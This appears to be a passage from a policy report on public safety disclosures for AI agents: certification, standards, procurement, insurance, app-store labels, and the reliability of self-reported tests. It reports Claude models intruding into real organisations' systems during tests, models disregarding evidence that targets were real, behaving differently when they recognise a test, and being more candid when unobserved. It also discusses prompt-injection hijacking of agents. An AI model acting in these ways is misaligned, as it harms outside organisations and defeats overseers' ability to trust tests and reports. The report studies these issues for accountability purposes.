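AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that gives evidence about prompt injection, but the public normally sees only that the agent passed. The detailed results go to the company, which can share them with customers in confidence. A pass is hard to interpret without the success rate and the test conditions. AIUC could fix this by publishing one page of results with each certificate, which could also go into an agent safety document.

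In all three schemes, the company seeking certification pays, so auditors and testers have a reason to keep it happy. AIUC's link to insurance partly counteracts this, because insurers lose money if certified agents fail. But a young certification business needs companies to pass.

### What Singapore asks firms to document

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Rushali describes it as the world's first governance framework written specifically for agents. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May. It incorporates feedback from more than 60 organisations and adds guidance on systems with several agents.

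The framework has four elements. A firm should assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, for instance by restricting the agent's tools and data. It should make people accountable, which includes dividing responsibility among the companies involved and deciding when a person must approve an action. It should use technical controls, test the agent before launch, and monitor and log its activity afterwards. Finally, it should give users what they need to use the agent responsibly.

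A firm that did all this would have written most of the first half of an agent safety document, covering permissions, approvals, responsible parties and logs. But it could keep nearly all of this in its own files. Only the information for users is meant for people outside the firm, such as what the agent can do, how it handles users' data and whom to contact when it goes wrong. That information resembles Marlpit's one-page summary but omits the worst known failure and any test results.

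Compliance with the framework is voluntary, though firms remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Buyers in Singapore could use the framework as a checklist and ask suppliers for a written answer on each element.

### European and international standards

In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the part of the law it covers. The work fell well behind schedule, which was one reason the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC released the first standard, on quality management, for public comment in October 2025.

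These standards are for high-risk systems. They could eventually establish how to test the cybersecurity of an agent that ranks job applicants. Marlpit could use the same tests on Clerk, but would have no legal reason to.

ETSI, another European standards body, has moved faster, publishing EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard sets basic security requirements for AI systems of any risk class and addresses threats that include prompt injection through outside content. It also calls for user guidance that explains a system's limitations and possible failures. It is the closest match to an agent safety document among the formal standards described here, but like the others it is voluntary, and a supplier could meet the guidance requirement with general warnings and no figures.

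SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC, handles international AI standards. Rushali reports that NIST's centre promotes American interests there, partly to keep rules drafted abroad from becoming the world standard for agents. This competition may slow agreement on details as specific as the contents of a safety document.

Guidance written by practitioners at OWASP lists the ten main risks for agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Companies that responded to NIST's January request cited the list, so it may influence later standards. But a company can cite it without disclosing how its agent performed against any of the risks.

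### How a voluntary scheme becomes a condition of business

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what buyers demand and what supervisors expect, particularly in finance. A standard can therefore become hard to avoid before any legislature requires it. This has happened with ordinary security standards and, in a few cases, has begun to happen with AI.

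**Government purchasing.** In a December 2025 memo, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to obtain certain documents when they buy large language models. These include an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to give feedback, and a model, system or data card. The documents were meant to help agencies check that models were politically neutral, so an agency could accept a card that contained nothing about tools or permissions. Still, the memo shows that a government can make documentation a condition of sale without passing a new law. The Energy Department already has an agent card template for its own agents and could ask suppliers to complete it.

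San José, California, worked with other public bodies on an AI FactSheet, a form in which vendors describe a system's purpose, data, performance and limits. The city also publishes a register of the AI systems it uses. If the form also covered an agent's tools, permissions and attack tests, it would be very close to an agent safety document, and residents could read the published parts without signing anything.

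**Corporate procurement.** Large companies commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, and many suppliers would struggle to sell to them without one. Buyers are starting to ask suppliers to meet AI standards too. Microsoft, for instance, asks some suppliers of AI systems for ISO/IEC 42001 certification through its supplier programme. A big buyer could just as easily ask for the results of test attacks on a supplier's agent.

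However, a big buyer usually receives this information in confidence and has little reason to demand that suppliers publish it. A small firm like Ashdown would benefit only if suppliers found it cheaper to publish one document than to answer hundreds of questionnaires.

**Insurance.** Insurers could make safety disclosure a condition of cover, much as many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, before selling a policy. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an American electronics manufacturer that had overstated how widely it used this protection, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An applicant that exaggerates its safety can therefore lose its cover when it needs it, which is a stronger incentive for accuracy than most of the schemes above provide.

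Insurance for agents is at an earlier stage. Since January 2026, standard American policy wordings have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, so some companies may need to buy that cover separately. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance for them on the basis of AIUC-1 certification, which involved attack tests. The insurer needs to see the test results but doesn't need to publish them.

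**Payment networks.** In 2004, card companies created PCI DSS, a security standard for handling card data. Shops that take cards must follow it under their contracts with banks, although it is not a law. The same companies are now writing rules for agents that shop. Mastercard announced in 2025 that agents would have to be registered and verified before they could pay through its Agent Pay system, and Visa introduced a protocol that lets shops recognise approved agents by their signed requests.

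These rules help a shop tell a genuine agent from a malicious program. As announced, they don't require a developer to publish how often the agent buys the wrong thing or obeys a hidden instruction. A card network has good reason to care about these failures, because it handles the disputes when customers reject a charge. It could refuse to register an agent with no spending limit or no recent test. But Clerk pays suppliers by bank transfer, so a card network's rules would cover only its travel bookings.

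**App marketplaces.** Google already controls access to Gmail messages, the data an email agent needs most. An outside company whose app reads these messages through its own servers generally has to pass a security assessment by an approved laboratory every year. The developer pays for the assessment, and the report is not public. The assessment mainly covers ordinary application security, so an agent could pass and still follow instructions hidden in a message.

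OpenAI comes closer to disclosing permissions. Its rules for apps inside ChatGPT require developers to correctly label which tools only read information and which can change or delete it. ChatGPT can then treat the riskier tools with more care. The labels describe each tool separately, so they would not reveal risky combinations of tools.

There is no well-known case of an insurer, payment network or marketplace requiring a full public safety document for an agent. Marketplaces seem best placed to start, because they already have a public page for each product and can impose the same form on every developer. Apple did this for privacy in December 2020, when it began requiring a standard label on how each new or updated app uses personal data. Google could add a similar page to its Gmail assessment, listing the agent's permissions, the actions it asks users to confirm and the result of a prompt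 injection test. Outside developers would have to complete it to keep their access to Gmail, but Google's own agents would be covered only if Google chose to apply the rule to them.

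## Can readers trust such documents, and do they change anything?

If Google required outside developers to submit a safety page before getting access to Gmail, it would probably publish whatever they wrote, much as Apple does with its privacy labels. Marlpit would choose and run Clerk's tests, decide which results to include and write the page. Some companies would lie, and recent cases at much larger developers suggest that companies acting in good faith also publish incomplete or mistaken accounts.

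### Selective reporting

A company can mislead readers by choosing which true statements to publish. Outsiders rarely see what it leaves out, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did when it read the internal version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting against their developers' intentions.

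Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in it was true.

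Another part of the report covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic wrote publicly that the gain was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

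Marlpit could do the same by advertising that "fewer than 4%" of attacks on Clerk succeed. Its test result was 3%, but the true rate could be as high as 5.2%. A template that requires the interval and the number of attacks would make this harder.

### Documents that no longer match the product

METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, assessing the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The delay of almost four months made that warning much less useful.

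Developers' own documents can also be late or missing. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reports that Google took so long to publish a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

A reviewer can at least make clear which version of a document their opinion covers. When Anthropic revised a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and explained how they differed. For agents, an app store could do part of this automatically by comparing the version number on the safety page with the one customers are running and showing a warning if they differ.

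### Test machines that were online

In four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm it worked with on the tests.

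An agent safety document can describe its tests carefully and still get the most important condition wrong, as Anthropic could have done if it had published a description of these tests. Marlpit reports that it tested Clerk on working copies of a mailbox and a bank connection, but readers can't tell whether the copies behaved like the real things, or whether one of them was actually real.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents was also incomplete. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs by July and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, added a fourth. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that staff later found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

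Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had written that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real, and that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. A safety document needs a place for dated corrections like this, so that people who read the first version can find out what changed.

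The tests also differed from ordinary use in ways that could overstate the risk. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards included in the released products, and their task was to break into a computer, which is not something an office email agent is asked to do. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But its usual pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, because none of them combined a task that had no legitimate solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real or simulated.

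### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, for instance because the names look invented or the data is unusually tidy, and behave differently. Its score then reflects only how it behaves in tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its *Risk Report* (2026) and concedes that such awareness may be more common than it believes. METR gave a similar warning in its March review of the sabotage report.

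Anthropic rebuilt the most serious of its incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The 30% might therefore overstate what they would do on a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

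The 3% figure for Clerk could be too low or too high, and it is hard to predict which. If Marlpit's test mailbox were full of companies called "Supplier 14", the model might be unusually careful because it detected a security test, which would make the figure too low. It might instead treat the payments as pretend and handle them carelessly, which would make the figure too high. Marlpit could reduce the problem by building the tests from real invoices with the names and account numbers changed. It could also check whether Clerk makes the same mistakes at the same rate in customers' accounts.

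### Testers who depend on the developer

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. This is nearly true of finished products, but government institutes and public contests have tested many models. A vendor that hopes to be hired again can please its client without lying, by using familiar attacks, stopping early and wording its findings gently.

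Nonprofit evaluators also have ties to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that many of them share donors and staff with each other and with AI companies. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce, and co-founded AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents.

These ties do not show that any published result is wrong. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, and in May METR (2026) concluded that one section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But readers can't see which criticisms an evaluator chose to omit, so it is reasonable to ask about the evaluator's interests.

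### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that company or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard, according to the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

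Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1's question about employment covers only the present, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR did tell its readers about the talks, and Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. A less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet and still answered that question correctly, although AEF-1 also has a general clause on conflicts.

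AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. The Forum could fix both gaps by adding a few questions.

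An evaluator that may never be invited back after a harsh report is much harder to protect. In its open letter of September 2026, the Forum asks for safeguards against retaliation and for funding that continues whatever the evaluator finds. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make their income less dependent on developers. The clearinghouse would need a budget, and most of it would probably go to frontier models.

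Giving outside reviewers more access can mean that more of their evidence is withheld from readers. For METR's October review, Anthropic could veto publication or cut any passage. It did neither, but METR had seen only the risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. With much more to read, METR reached a better-informed verdict in November, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, which would be a good model for any outside test report.

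Marlpit would more likely hire a small security firm for a week than have a METR team work in its offices. The firm could still attach a completed AEF-1 checklist to its report. It could also state who paid for the review and who could change the report's text, which readers would want to know.

### Signatures, logs, inspectors and fines

Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, with criminal penalties for knowingly certifying a false report. A similar signature on Clerk's document would give one named director a strong reason to ask whether the send tool was switched on during the tests. But it would not catch an honest mistake. For example, a manager at Anthropic could have signed a statement that the test machines were offline, believing it was true.

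Logs can reveal that kind of mistake because they record what the agent did and which systems it reached, but the search has to cover the right logs, as Anthropic's first attempt shows. In its second search, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so it relied on its own model to find its models' misconduct. Anthropic has since given METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

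An inspector could compare an embedded agent's logs with its published test results. Clerk broke a rule in 1.5% of Marlpit's ordinary test tasks. If an inspector read 1,000 randomly chosen tasks from customers' accounts, about 15 violations would match that figure, and as many as 32 would fit within its margin of error. Fifty violations would suggest that the tests were easier than real work. The inspector would have to read customers' invoices, so Marlpit would need the customers' permission or a way to hide the names.

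A regulator with legal powers can read evidence without the company's consent, including evidence that the company has good reason to keep from competitors. But few regulators have staff who can judge an attack test. Brundage (2026) notes that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

Fines for false claims, which the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes seek, only work if someone can show that a claim is false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Claims about an accounting agent are often much simpler to check. Anyone with a Marlpit account can test whether Clerk asks before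 paying £300. The threat of a fine should therefore keep the entries on permissions and confirmations fairly honest. It will do less to make attack success rates reliable, because a company can legally lower its rate by choosing weaker attacks.

### How completely do developers fill in model cards?

Hugging Face encourages developers to add a model card to each AI model they share on the site. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?*. Fewer than half of the models in the study had a card, though the popular ones usually did. Developers tend to write down what they already know and skip sections that would require them to run tests or admit weaknesses. About 74% of the cards had something in the section on training, compared with about 17% for limitations and 15% for evaluation.

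The same will probably happen with agents if the template is optional, and the HubSpot cards already fit the pattern. The problem may be less severe for paid products, since many people who share models on Hugging Face are hobbyists or students with no customers to answer to.

Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. So documentation may help developers attract users, which gives them a reason to write it. The experiment cannot show whether people chose safer models.

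### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A public ranking is one way to push companies to disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers of large AI models out of 100. Developers get one point, for example, for disclosing what workers earn for labelling data.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score was 37 for ten developers in October 2023 and 58 for 14 developers six months later. For the second round, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and each report included, on average, previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Much of the improvement therefore came from companies disclosing new information when asked.

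*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 40, down 18 points. The drop is partly due to the researchers changing the indicators and adding companies. The changes in ranking are more informative. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first to last, OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last, and AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

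In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the other nine, with about five times as many points on data, labour and computing power. This may be because business buyers ask more questions, but four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

A ranking of agents might shame the least transparent developers into publishing something. It would have less information to draw on than the 2024 Index did, because most companies did not reply when the AI Agent Index asked them to check their entries. A rising transparency score also would not show that a developer's product had become safer.

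### What happened with app privacy labels

Apple's privacy labels are the closest precedent for a compulsory safety page. Developers fill them in themselves, and many are wrong. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, examined 1,759 iPhone apps. About 22% had labels declaring no data collection, yet 80% of those contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking company's servers as soon as someone opened them. The figures for the other apps were higher, at 94% and 91%, so the labels still carried some information.

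Labels also become outdated. Balash, Ali and colleagues followed about 1.6 million apps for more than a year in *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022). Nearly two years after Apple began requiring labels, 70.1% of the apps had one. Hardly any developers changed a label after writing it, and those who did usually reported more data collection than before. A form that developers fill in once would not be enough for an agent that gains a new tool every month.

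The evidence on whether people use the labels is mixed. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that the structure and terms confused them, and that the labels weren't connected to the settings where users could act on them. But Bian, Ma and Tang (2021), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no such labels at the time. After a label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14% relative to the Android version. The fall was larger for apps that collected more data or were easier to replace. Apple also began asking iPhone users for permission to track them in 2021, which may account for part of the difference, but the result suggests that some people do look at the labels.

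The parts of a label that a platform can check for itself should carry over best. Google knows whether an email agent has permission to send mail, so it could fill in that entry without asking the developer. But it doesn't know how often hidden instructions hijack the agent, and Apple's experience suggests that many developers would fill in that entry with whatever looks harmless unless someone checked. An office manager also can't replace an accounting package as easily as a free game, so Marlpit might lose fewer customers over bad results than the 14% suggests.

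### Objections to requiring the document

**Most users will not read these documents.** In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. That is too few for companies to worry about losing customers over bad terms.

A safety document can still help customers who never read it, because others read it on their behalf, such as procurement staff, journalists, insurers and reviewers who compare accounting packages. These readers need numbers in a standard form, which a licence agreement doesn't provide. An office manager may see only a line in a review, "pays up to £1,000 a day without asking", but that would be enough to make them change the setting. Obscure products may have no reviewers, so for those the warning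 has to appear on the screen where the customer connects the bank account.

Publishing the success rate of attacks helps attackers a little. A criminal who learns that 3% of attacks on Clerk work might target it instead of a rival with a rate of 0.5%. But attackers can also open an account and test Clerk themselves, while a customer with twelve staff cannot run 400 attacks before buying. Keeping the rate secret therefore hurts customers more than attackers, as long as Marlpit withholds the attack methods and any unfixed flaws.

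**Disclosure burdens small firms.** Writing the document costs little if a program fills in most of it from the product's settings, but the tests are expensive, and Marlpit would have to repeat some of them with every major release. Small companies should still not be exempt, because a payment agent from a firm of ten people can empty an account as quickly as one from Microsoft. It would be better to base the duty on what the agent can do. A read-only agent might need one page and no attack tests, while an agent that can pay strangers would need the full set of tests.

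Platforms such as Stanchion could also test the parts their customers share. Some small developers would still drop a feature because they could not afford to test it, which seems acceptable when the feature is unsupervised payments.

**Disclosure becomes a box-ticking exercise.** This objection has the most evidence behind it, including the labels on which companies deny collecting any data and the model cards that list no limitations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. A company could present a completed form in court as proof that it had been careful.

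The best defence is to ask for facts that could turn out to be false. A company can answer "Do you test for prompt injection?" by ticking a box. It is better to ask how many attacks were tried, how many succeeded, and whether the send tool was on, because an inspector can rerun a sample to check the answers. Whoever writes the template should also test it. They could give twenty buyers the completed documents for a safe agent and a dangerous one, then delete every field that doesn't help the buyers tell the two agents apart.
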